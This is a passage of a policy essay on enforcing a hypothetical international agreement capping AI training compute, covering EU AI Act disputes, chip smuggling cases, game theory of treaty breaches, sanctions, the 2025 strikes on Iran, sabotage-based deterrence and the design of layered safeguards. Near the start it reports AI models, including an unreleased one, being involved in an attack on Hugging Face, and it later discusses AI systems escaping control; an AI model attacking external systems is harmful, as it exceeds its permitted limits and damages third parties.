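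The opposing argument relies on Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them as well as selling them. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On this reading, a company that already sells powerful models in Europe has to manage the dangers of its research, even if an unreleased model is itself exempt.

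The dispute may also depend on what each model did. According to KQED, the attack on Hugging Face involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, so the Commission could argue that this model was already on the market. That argument would not apply to the unreleased model.

A broad exemption would leave a serious gap, because the most capable models exist inside companies before anyone can buy them. Legislators could close it without regulating every experiment, for example by applying a few security and reporting duties to any test in which a model might reach external systems.

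Politics could weaken enforcement even if the Commission wins the legal argument. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and the formal probes could worsen that dispute. The Commission might hesitate to impose a billion-euro fine if it expected tariffs in return, and a company that foresaw this would fear the fine less.

### The longer record of export controls

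AI safety laws are too new to show whether penalties change companies' conduct. American export controls on computing hardware have a longer record, with several concluded cases, but it is only partly encouraging.

In April 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling more than 7.4 million drives to the Chinese company Huawei in 2020 and 2021 without the licences that US officials said it needed. The drives were worth about $1.1 billion. Seagate's two main competitors had stopped supplying Huawei when the rules changed, which left Seagate with the business. Seagate said it had believed at the time that the sales were legal.

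The penalty was the largest of its kind that the US Commerce Department had ever imposed, and officials estimated that it was more than twice Seagate's profit on the sales. A penalty of twice the profit meets Becker's condition only if the company expects at least a 50% chance of having to pay. A regulator may be able to create that expectation in a large public company that ships millions of drives under its own name, but probably not in a small trader who relabels boxes.

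The case of Hao Global, a Texas company, is closer to the second kind. The company and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. In less than a year, they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, using false paperwork to conceal what the chips were and where they were going. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, which a smuggler cannot treat as a business expense.

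Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000, which is more than the whole hidden stock in the invented agreement. If each chip cost about $30,000, the Hao Global case involved roughly 5,000 chips, or 4% of that estimate. Other prosecutions raise the share, but most smuggled chips probably got through. This is very uncertain because nobody has a count of successful smuggling.

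The researchers noted that the US export-control agency had a single officer covering Southeast Asia and Australia, a region many smuggled chips passed through. More officers, or chips that report their location, would directly raise the chance of a penalty. Longer prison sentences would help less if smugglers rarely expect to be caught.

The government has also changed what it forbids. In December 2025, on the day prosecutors announced the Hao Global case, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved customers in China. Legal sales reduce the profit from smuggling and should improve compliance, but they do so by supplying some of the chips the controls had been keeping out.

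## Responses to breaches by states

States cannot fine or imprison one another, so the simplest penalty for breaking an agreement is for the other parties to stop keeping it too. Whether this threat deters a state depends on how much the state gains by cheating, how soon the others notice, and how much it cares about the future.

### When the threat of ending cooperation works

Suppose two states decide every year whether to keep an agreement. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both comply and 1 if both cheat. A state that cheats while the other complies gets 5. Each state announces that it will comply until the other cheats and will then never comply again.

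Let δ be the weight a state gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's, as in the tariff model of Downs and colleagues. Complying forever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3 ÷ (1 − δ). Cheating brings 5 in the first year and 1 in every later year. A state therefore does at least as well by complying if:

3 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ ÷ (1 − δ)

This simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. The state gains 2 once and then loses 2 every year, so it complies if next year matters at least half as much as this year.

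Slow detection makes this harder. If the other side takes three years to notice, the cheat collects 5 in each of those years before the losses begin. The condition becomes δ³ ≥ 0.5, so δ must be at least about 0.79.

Most governments probably care enough about next year to pass the first test, but a leader who might lose power may not. Suppose a leader gives next year a weight of 0.95 but has a 50% chance of being overthrown before then, and doesn't care what happens after losing power. The effective weight is 0.475, which is too low even if breaches are detected immediately.

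### When one breach is enough

The calculation assumes that the other party can take away the benefits of cheating by ending cooperation. This is true of tariffs, but may not be true of a weapon or AI system that gives its owner a lasting advantage.

Suppose a successful breach brings 20 every year from then on, whatever the other party does, while a breach that the other party stops in time leaves the cheat with 1 a year. If s is the chance of success, the threat deters cheating only if:

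20s + (1 − s) ≤ 3

The threat therefore deters cheating only if the chance of success is below about 11%. This limit doesn't depend on the discount factor, because success and failure both last forever, so even a very patient state would cheat if its odds were better. Harsher punishment helps somewhat. If the cheat lost 10 a year after failing, the threat would work up to a 43% chance of success. But no punishment for failure would deter a state that was certain to succeed, so deterrence in the invented agreement depends heavily on keeping the time margin above zero.

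The figure of 20 also depends on what the government believes. MIRI expects leaders who think superintelligence would kill everyone to enforce a ban aggressively, and such leaders would also see little to gain from cheating. The other governments need to deter one that trusts its own engineers to control the system, because it would expect to gain enormously from cheating.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

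Permanently ending an agreement after one breach is also dangerous because inspectors make mistakes. If inspectors wrongly report a breach in 5% of years and any reported breach ends the agreement, it has a 60% chance of lasting ten years (0.95^10) and a 36% chance of lasting twenty.

Edward Green and Robert Porter studied a similar problem among companies in a 1984 article. Members of a cartel agree to produce less so that prices stay high, but each sees only the market price, not the others' output. A low price may mean that someone has cheated or that customers are buying less. In their model, the members respond to any price below a set level by competing for a fixed period, then cooperate again.

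Nobody in the model cheats, so every price war punishes companies that did nothing wrong. They still have to fight these price wars, because cheating would become profitable if they ignored low prices.

The same approach would let an agreement between states survive false findings. With the payoffs above and a δ of 0.9, a two-year suspension is enough to deter cheating that the other side notices within a year. If detection takes three years, the suspension has to last five years. If false findings occur in 5% of the years when the agreement is in force, two-year suspensions would leave it in force about 91% of the time.

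Forgiveness also helps when each state copies the other's last move, because one accidental breach otherwise sets off a cycle of retaliation. In 1995 Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod tested strategies in a computer tournament in which moves sometimes went wrong by accident. Copying worked well when modified with either generosity, which means letting some breaches go unpunished, or contrition, which means accepting punishment for one's own mistake without retaliating. Too much generosity invites cheating, though, and contrition requires a state to admit its mistake.

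In her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, Elinor Ostrom examined communities that had shared forests, pastures and irrigation water for generations, and listed graduated sanctions among the features their arrangements had in common. In some Japanese villages, a guard who caught someone cutting grass too early might demand a little cash and sake. Serious or repeated offences could lead to ostracism and eventually banishment.

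A small first penalty is a light burden on an honest offender, and it shows everyone else that the guards are catching violations. But the villagers Ostrom studied saw each other daily, and one stolen load of grass did not ruin the meadow. For dangerous technology, the first penalty should depend on how much harm the breach could do as well as on the state's record.

### Punishment that also hurts the punisher

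When a state suspends cooperation to punish a cheat, it loses the benefits of cooperation too. In the example above, both states get 1 a year during the punishment, but both would get 3 if they ended it and resumed cooperation. A cheat that expects the other state to end the punishment for this reason will not be deterred by the threat.

The economist Scott Barrett's work on environmental treaties, including his 2003 book *Environment and Statecraft*, centers on the harm that states do to themselves when they punish a breach. If one of twenty states pollutes too much and the other nineteen retaliate by polluting more, they damage their own environment. The more states a treaty has, the more they lose by retaliating this way, and the more tempted they are to renegotiate instead. Barrett concluded that when cooperation would bring large gains, states can often sustain either a demanding treaty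 with few members or an undemanding one with many.

The difficulty is worse for dangerous AI. If one state in the hypothetical agreement carried out an illegal training run and the other nineteen responded by abandoning the cap, there could be twenty runs above it. The parties should keep the cap and withdraw something else that the violator values.

Game theorists' partial solution is to make the cheat compensate the injured party, so that the injured party prefers punishing the breach to forgiving it. Under the invented agreement, a state that broke the rules could hand over some of its chips or pay for extra inspections before it recovered its full rights. The state would have to agree to this, but it would remain excluded if it refused.

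From 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer banned imports of CFCs from countries outside the treaty. They later banned CFC exports to those countries and imports from them of some products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. These penalties cost members little to impose because they protected members' own manufacturers from competitors that still used CFCs. They also made it harder for production to move abroad.

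The threat of trade restrictions also became stronger as more countries joined, because a country that stayed outside had fewer places to buy and sell. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the treaty. Trade restrictions were not the only reason, since chemical companies had developed substitutes and rich countries paid much of the cost of switching in poorer ones.

Members also put trade pressure on a state inside the treaty. In 1995 Russia warned that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. The other members sought limits on its exports of the chemicals and tied financial help to its progress, and Russian production ended in 2000. This response combined managerial help with enforcement, and probably neither would have been enough alone.

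Advanced chips could play a similar role, because few countries make them or the equipment needed to produce them. Members could refuse to supply any state that stayed outside the agreement or broke it. The main difference is that selling chips is very profitable, so the supplying countries would bear most of the cost, though the other members could agree in advance to share the losses. The American decision to allow H200 sales to China also shows how quickly a supplier's policy can change. Cutting off supplies would not affect chips that the cheating state had already hidden.

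### How often economic sanctions work

The best-known study of sanctions is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott. The third edition, published in 2007 with Barbara Oegg as an additional author, examined 204 cases since the First World War and judged 34% successful. A case counted as a success if the target met at least part of the demand and the sanctions contributed substantially to that outcome.

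Sanctions worked in about half of the cases with modest aims, such as freeing a prisoner, but in only about three in ten of those meant to weaken the target's military power. Stopping a dangerous weapons or AI programme is closer to the second kind of aim.

Robert Pape argued in 1997 that even these results were far too generous. An earlier edition had counted 40 successes among 115 cases. He accepted only five of the 40, which put the success rate below 5% of all cases. He thought that force had settled 18 of the others and that the target had never given in in eight. He excluded six as trade disputes and considered three impossible to judge.

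Elliott replied that Pape was asking whether sanctions work alone, although governments nearly always combine them with other pressure. Both approaches are reasonable. Pape's figure is a reason not to rely on sanctions as a substitute for force, while the higher figure is more useful to a government deciding whether to add sanctions to diplomacy and military threats.

More recent data cover many more cases but have not settled the argument. The Global Sanctions Data Base, which Gabriel Felbermayr and colleagues introduced in 2020, contains 729 cases from 1950 to 2016. By its measure, which relies largely on what governments said about their own aims, the success rate rose until about 1995 and then fell.

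These figures may all understate how useful the threat of sanctions is, because a count of imposed sanctions misses threats that worked without them. Clifton Morgan and colleagues built another database that includes threats, with 1,412 cases between 1945 and 2005. Even that database would miss a state that never considered cheating because it feared sanctions.

Slow responses are a bigger problem for the invented agreement. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006, and the deal limiting its nuclear programme came in July 2015. In between, Iran increased its centrifuges from a few hundred to about 19,000. The sanctions probably helped to produce the deal, but a response that takes more than eight years cannot stop a 289-day training run.

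### Sabotage, force and the strikes on Iran

States have often tried to disable dangerous programmes directly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes. The results have varied. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger secret programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Israel also bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria did not rebuild it.

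The attacks on Iran in June 2025 are a more recent test. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, mainly because it had failed to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites. Iran announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and the agency planned to inspect it on 13 June. Israel began bombing that morning, so the inspection never took place. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June.

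The finding did not authorise an attack. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) recalls resolutions by the agency's members that treat armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities as violations of the UN Charter. Israel's prime minister justified the strikes by saying that Iran could otherwise build a nuclear weapon "in a very short time", according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA warns nuclear non-proliferation regime 'is on the line'*. Iran denied having a weapons programme.

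The attacks did severe physical damage. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reported that three enrichment plants held more than 20,000 centrifuges before the attacks. Satellite images indicated direct hits on the underground halls at Natanz, and the agency expected very significant damage at Fordow, which lies under a mountain. The bombing also hit seven facilities known to have held nuclear material and workshops that made centrifuge parts. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025), from the Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group, concluded that the attacks had destroyed or disabled every installed centrifuge, almost 22,000 by its count.

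A state can move containers of uranium much more easily than it can move an underground plant. Nobody outside Iran knows how much of its 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% survived, or where all of it is. The IAEA believes more than 200 kg remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

American intelligence agencies estimated that Iran would have needed three to six months to build a bomb before the attacks, and nine months to a year after them. These estimates cover making the weapon as well as its material, so they are longer than the breakout times quoted earlier. The United States and Israel began attacking Iran again on 28 February 2026, but after two months of war the estimate had not changed, according to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources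 say*. Some analysts thought the first attacks had left few large nuclear targets that could be destroyed safely.

### What happened to inspection

IAEA inspectors visited Fordow three days before the bombing began and the pilot plant at Natanz a day later. By the end of June 2025 the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with it.

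Talks that summer produced little. In August, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran offered to report on the damaged sites within a month of a new arrangement and then negotiate access. The agency replied that Iran could not suspend its existing obligations. The two sides agreed on a procedure in Cairo on 9 September, but Iran cancelled it on 20 November after the agency's board passed a resolution demanding full cooperation. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) treats the resolution as the immediate cause.

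In February 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its most enriched uranium. The agency asked to inspect them, but Iran refused, arguing that continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The new attacks began three weeks later.

By late 2026 IAEA inspectors could visit Iran's undamaged power station at Bushehr but none of the bombed sites. Bushehr was the only place they had inspected in the previous quarter (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). On 15 November an Iranian deputy foreign minister ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war had definitively ended and Iran's conditions had been met. He also suspected that the inspections were meant to show how well American weapons had worked (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire :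 Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA*, 2026). Two weeks later Iran's nuclear chief said the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

The suspicion about American weapons may be an excuse, but a report on what survived an attack would help the attacker choose its next targets. The nuclear chief added that Iran had built underground sites because it feared attack, so the threat of force may have made its programme harder to inspect long before the bombing.

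Supporters of the strikes have a serious case. Iran had been restricting inspectors since 2021, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had already lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. Bombing stopped enrichment at every plant known to be operating, which two decades of diplomacy and sanctions had not done. In late October 2026, the IAEA's director general told the Security Council that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities.

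The strikes lengthened breakout time, the time needed to make a bomb, by perhaps six months. But the bombed sites then went more than 17 months without an inspection, so the strikes also made detection time unknown. Satellites would probably reveal a large new construction project, but they would be much less likely to reveal a small hidden plant that enriched the missing uranium further.

Force did not make Iran more willing to negotiate either, at least in the short run. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) reports an assessment to this effect from July 2026, when the United States and Iran were still exchanging attacks. States that use force against a programme should therefore plan how to get inspectors back in and what to offer in return.

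### Deterring AI projects by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that the threat of sabotage could restrain AI development even without a treaty. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. The paper was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

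One argument for deterrence is that a state has reason to disable a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeds, because the rival might either lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate every other state. Knowing this, the rival may decide not to try.

A state could start with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centres. To make this safer, Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that states explain their escalation steps to each other, build data centres away from cities, and use inspections to show that ordinary AI projects pose no threat.

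The proposal is partly a forecast that states will behave this way whether or not anyone recommends it, so it calls on governments to prepare to keep the situation stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* agrees that this may happen by default, but notes that stability requires each side to see what the other is doing and to be able to sabotage it.

Critics doubt that states would see enough of their rivals' AI projects. Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that a rival might miss a sudden advance, or mistake harmless work for a dangerous project and attack it. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that year that leading AI projects need huge data centres and many employees, so they are hard to hide from a capable intelligence service. Their reply is convincing for today's largest projects, but it will be less so if better methods let a state do the same work with 10,000 chips in an ordinary building.

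Escalation is the most worrying problem. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) generally favours deterrence over an AI race, partly because deterrence would slow both sides down. But it warns that developers may learn to protect their projects against spies and hackers, which would leave only the threat of a missile strike, possibly against a country with nuclear weapons. Defenders of MAIM answer that a race to superintelligence would also risk war, and that states can try limited sabotage first. Both points are fair, but good security would rule out limited sabotage, and every AI company has other reasons to want that security.

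It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. A nuclear test is unmistakable, but AI models improve gradually and no single release marks the start of superintelligence. Peter Wildeford, another critic, has questioned whether states could agree on a threshold or enforce it by sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence has often worked with imprecise red lines, and that states could focus on AI systems doing AI research with little human involvement. By September 2026, however, Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26% of its AI research and development work under human supervision. A rival would have to decide whether the line was at 30%, 60% or 90%, and would probably have no reliable way to measure the share.

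A treaty could make the threat of sabotage safer. Under the hypothetical agreement, the red line would be a set number of undeclared chips or a refused inspection, and a panel would decide whether a state had crossed it. MIRI's proposal combines monitoring with the threat of force in this way, and the MIRI researcher who defends it calls it "verification at gunpoint". States that could retaliate would still have to believe the threat.

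Destroying a data centre leaves behind the model files and the researchers' knowledge, much as the bombing of Iran left behind uranium and expertise. If a copy of a partly trained model is stored elsewhere, the owner can resume training it on other chips.

### A response ladder for the invented agreement

In the hypothetical agreement, the secret training run would reach the danger line on day 289, and the parties plan to stop it by day 240. Suppose that after the alarm on day 120, the accused state refuses to let inspectors in on day 124 and ignores the order to switch off its chips. The panel can rule on the refusal by day 130 without first establishing what the chips are doing.

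| Day of the run | Step | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | Suppliers stop deliveries of chips, memory and spare parts | Prevents the state from expanding the project, but does not stop the run |
| 135 | Members suspend the state's vote and its use of data centres abroad | Imposes a cost within days and is easy to reverse |
| 145 | Members freeze assets and restrict trade, and promise in writing to lift every measure if the site shuts down | Gives the government 35 days to change its mind |
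| 180 | The panel rules on the training run itself, and members with the means disrupt the site's power, cooling or networks | May stop the run within weeks without killing anyone |
| 210 | As a last resort, members destroy the site's power supply or chips | Stops the run within days, at the risk of war |
| 240 | Members confirm that the run has stopped | Leaves 49 days if an earlier step has failed |

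Members would have to prepare the later steps during the earlier ones, because they would probably miss the deadline if they began planning a cyberattack on day 180. They would also need to settle the legal basis in advance, because international law generally forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, which a permanent member could veto.

Chips with built-in controls could provide a faster and less violent option. In *Part III* of their study of such controls, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe chips with a separate processor that could enforce agreed rules. If the chips needed a licence that expired every month, members could decline to renew it. But a flaw in the mechanism might let one group of states switch off another's chips at will, and a state that cheated carefully would use older chips without the controls.

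Each step in the response should require stronger evidence than the last. The earlier rule for weighing errors is dangerous when applied to force, because following it would mean attacking even when the evidence is very weak, if the possible catastrophe is large enough. American officials made similar arguments about Iraq before 2003. Members should attack only when reversible measures have failed and several independent kinds of evidence agree, even though this risks acting too late.

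Stopping the run would not end the danger, because by day 240 the state would have completed about 83% of the computation needed to reach the danger line. If it kept a copy of the model and moved to an equally large hidden site, it could finish in 49 days. The response therefore has to secure the chips, and members should keep looking for other sites before they lift sanctions.

Most breaches would need a much milder response. At the original level of efficiency, a state with 1,000 undeclared chips would take about 79 years to reach the danger line. A letter, a recount and a modest charge would be enough for a first offence. Deliveries would be suspended if the state did it again.

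The ladder of responses works only while breakout takes many months. After one year of threefold improvement, even the faster detection and automatic shutdown described earlier would leave members only 26 days to deal with a refusal. They could suspend deliveries and threaten sanctions, but they would then have to disable the site almost immediately. A state considering cheating in the second year would therefore face either a very dangerous response or no response.

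### How to recognise an empty threat

A threat is probably empty if carrying it out needs the consent of someone who will refuse. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, 15 months after finding it in breach, although Russia and China could veto any new sanctions. In Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility".

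Demands without a deadline are another warning sign. In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and again urged it to let inspectors return. The agency now asks for "incremental steps", according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Small steps may be the most realistic way to resume inspections, but asking for them also suggests that nobody expects Iran to face further consequences if it refuses. The United States has shown that it will use force against Iran, but the threat of consequences for refusing inspections is weak.

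Threats can also lose force when the states making them act in their own interest. Exporters may ask for exemptions, or trade with the accused state may grow while governments talk about restricting it. Members may also threaten a severe final penalty, such as war, without agreeing on smaller ones. A state that knows its rivals will not start a war over 5,000 undeclared chips may then hide 5,000 more.

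An accused state also needs to believe that the punishment will stop if it complies. The United States reimposed sanctions in 2018 while Iran was still keeping to the nuclear deal, which gave Iran less reason to trust a later promise of relief. The parties to the invented agreement could rehearse lifting sanctions as well as imposing them. Each government should be able to name the official who would sign each order, and show that its customs officers and banks could carry it out within the time the ladder allows.

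## Designing a regime that survives breaches

No penalty deters every state. Suppose each of the twenty states in the invented agreement has a 5% chance of breaking it in any year, independently of the others. At least one state would then break it in 64% of years (1 − 0.95^20). The members should expect about ten breaches a decade and need to plan for what follows each one.

Suppose also that three barriers stand between a breach and a catastrophe, and that each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, one breach in 1,000 gets past all three, and the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is about 1%. A common-cause failure changes this result completely:

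P = 1 − (1 − b × (c + (1 − c) × f))^n

Here b is the yearly chance that a state commits a breach, c is the chance that one event defeats all the barriers at once, and f is the chance that they all fail separately. The exponent n is the number of states multiplied by the number of years, or 200 for twenty states over ten years. If c is 2% rather than zero, the chance of a catastrophe rises from 1% to about 19%.

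| Design | Chance of catastrophe in ten years |
|---|---|
| Three independent barriers | 1% |
| The same, with a 2% chance of common-cause failure | 19% |
| A fourth barrier that the same event also defeats | 18% |
| Three barriers, with the common-cause chance cut to 1% | 10% |
| Three barriers, with half as many breaches | 10% |

The rates are invented, but the pattern holds for any similar numbers. Adding barriers soon stops helping unless the new ones survive the event that defeats the old ones. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut the power lines and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators, so more generators in the same basements would not have helped.

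### The barriers and their costs

The earlier calculations were for 100,000 hidden chips, but a state could also break out openly by expelling the inspectors and using its declared chips. With a million H100-equivalents, it would reach the danger line in about 29 days. The other members would know immediately, but they would still need the 60 days they have allowed for stopping a run.

A **limit on chip stocks** addresses this. If members need 60 days, no state should be able to seize more than about 480,000 H100-equivalents. The limit would rule out an enormous amount of computing, most of it harmless. OpenAI alone had an estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten found caps on chip production in only two of the eight proposals they reviewed.

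**Splitting inputs among the parties** would let a state own more chips than it could seize if it broke the agreement. It could keep 480,000 at home and the rest in other members' data centres, where the hosts would cut the power after a breach. Iran accepted something similar in 2015, when it shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia. However, owners would have to trust foreign governments with their trade secrets, and a host might switch off the chips over an unrelated dispute.

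Members could also require **monitored sites** for all advanced chips. Inspectors would watch the work there. If they could not establish what some chips were doing, the operator would turn those chips off and the inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. As a last resort, the operator could cut power to the whole building from one point. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable even if every subtler method fails, but only one of the eight proposals, the MIRI draft, would gather chips this way. Gathering them also creates attractive targets for theft and missile strikes, and the host state's soldiers could still seize the sites.

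**Hardware that restricts use** would keep working after inspectors had left, but rival states would have to trust the same device. American intelligence has long been suspected of planting weaknesses in encryption standards, and a hidden flaw in a chip could be harder to find. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that two rival blocs each build a security processor for the same chip, to the same specification. The chip would lock if the two processors gave different outputs, so neither bloc could exploit a flaw in its own processor unless the other's had the same flaw. They hope this would raise the cost of the security measures from about 5% of the chip's cost to only about 10%.

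Inspectors would also take finished chips apart to look for tampering. If they tested one in 1,000 at random, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one altered chip in a batch of 1,000 altered chips, and would almost certainly find one if there were 100,000. Random testing therefore protects well against a large illegal training run but poorly against the theft of a finished model, which may take only one altered device. Chips made before the new design also remain a problem until their owners register or scrap them.

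*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a software version of the same idea, in which states deploy AI agents built to refuse any instruction that would breach a chosen treaty. This could prevent many casual breaches by officials or the agents themselves. But a government that wanted to cheat would use a different agent, so other states would need proof of which agents it was running.

**A threshold well below the danger level** leaves room for error. In the invented agreement, a state that exceeds the cap by half is still far below the danger level, so members can argue about the breach calmly. The drawbacks, described earlier, are that a low cap burdens harmless projects and that members must keep lowering it as training methods improve.

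Members also need to **keep a response ready**, with trained staff, signed orders and agreed ways of sharing the losses from a trade cut-off. This costs money every year, even when there is no breach. The military preparations may also frighten the states they are meant to reassure, because preparing to disable a rival's data centre looks the same whether or not the rival has cheated.

Finally, **defences** reduce the harm if a dangerous system exists anyway. Hospitals and power companies can fix software flaws and practise working without computers. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers, and governments can stockpile vaccines and protective equipment. These measures are expensive, but they also help against accidents and non-members. They would do little against a system far more capable than its opponents, which is the danger MIRI has in mind.

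### Which barriers fail together

The best way to look for common causes is to start from the events and ask what each would disable.

| Event | What fails | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| A state expels inspectors and seizes its sites | Monitoring and power cut-offs at home | Chips held abroad, restrictive hardware, defences |
| Training methods suddenly improve | Stock limits, the threshold, and any response planned for the old breakout time | Monitored sites, defences |
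| Someone finds a flaw in the security processors | Hardware restrictions and the records that the chips keep | Inspectors, power cut-offs, chips held abroad |
| Thieves copy a dangerous model | Every control on training | Controls on large-scale use, defences |
| Two major members go to war | Inspections, joint responses, chips held in enemy territory | Restrictive hardware, defences |

Better training methods are the most worrying entry because they weaken three barriers at once without anyone breaking a rule. All three barriers depend on the same estimate of how much computation a dangerous system needs, so a regime that relied only on them would have roughly the protection of a single barrier.

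The table also supports using a mix of barriers that different people control in different places. A state that seizes its own data centres still doesn't control chips abroad, and a hacker who defeats a security processor still has to get the power turned back on. War is harder to plan for, because rivals that hold each other's chips can use them as leverage. Members could put the chips in neutral countries instead, but the host would need enough protection to refuse a powerful owner's demands.

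### Keeping the agreement alive after a breach

Barriers limit the damage from a breach, but the agreement can still collapse if other members respond by leaving. The default rules of international law make this more likely. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a serious breach can allow any party to suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. Lawyers usually cite disarmament treaties as the main example. In an agreement with twenty members, one illegal training run might therefore free the other nineteen to start their own.

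Treaties can replace this default with their own terms. The invented agreement could list which benefits members may withdraw, such as votes and chip deliveries, and match the length of the suspension to the size of the breach. It should also make some duties impossible to suspend. Members would still have to obey their own caps, and inspectors would keep visiting the offender, because a state that has just cheated needs the closest monitoring. The suspension would end on fixed terms, as in the forgiving strategies described earlier.

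New START shows both the value and the limits of separating a treaty's duties from one another. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, but both governments said they would keep to the limits on weapons, and apparently they did, at least approximately. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators, said both had stayed within the limits, according to The Pulse of NH's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that the deployed-warhead limit may have been exceeded slightly during parts of 2024. Inspections might have settled the question had they resumed.

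The treaty survived three years of this and ended only when its term ran out. It had entered into force in February 2011 for ten years, and the parties had already used the single five-year extension it allowed. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep the main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump called this a good idea, but the United States had not replied when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. The two governments reportedly agreed to keep talking, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, but no legal limit replaced the treaty's caps of 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers on each side.

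An agreement on dangerous technology should therefore have review dates instead of an expiry date. The old limits would stay in force until members agreed on new ones, so a government could not end them simply by failing to answer a letter. States may be less willing to join on those terms, which is a reason to give them other kinds of flexibility.

#### Escape clauses

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, a 2001 article by Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner, analyzes escape clauses in trade agreements. Governments sign these agreements without knowing what political pressure they will face later. In the article's model, an escape clause lets a government break a rule temporarily if it accepts a penalty, then return to full membership. This makes agreements easier to reach and more durable, because a government in a crisis has an alternative to cheating or leaving.

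The price of an exception has to be high enough to discourage routine use and low enough that a government in serious trouble will pay it. Suppose an exception is worth 2 to a government in a normal year and 10 in a crisis, and costs the other members 5. A charge of 5, paid to those members, leaves them no worse off, and the government will use the exception only in a crisis.

The United States used a clause of this kind in March 2002 to put tariffs of up to 30% on imported steel. Judges at the World Trade Organization ruled that the country had not met the clause's conditions, the European Union prepared to retaliate, and President George W. Bush removed the tariffs in December 2003. The steel industry got 21 months of protection, and the trading system continued much as before.

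For dangerous AI, an escape clause can cover only conduct that stays safely below the danger line. A state fighting an epidemic might get six months to train a medical model at 2e26 FLOP, twice the cap, at a monitored site with extra inspectors at its own expense. A 1e27 FLOP run would be unacceptable whatever fee the state paid. The clause's compute limit also has to fall as training methods improve, since if efficiency tripled each year, a 2e26 FLOP run would be well past the danger line after two years.

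#### North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

A state can also leave a treaty legally, or claim to. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. In early 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two North Korean sites that might have revealed undeclared plutonium. In March North Korea announced that it was withdrawing. It suspended the withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme.

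That deal broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, because it had already served all but one day of its notice period ten years earlier.

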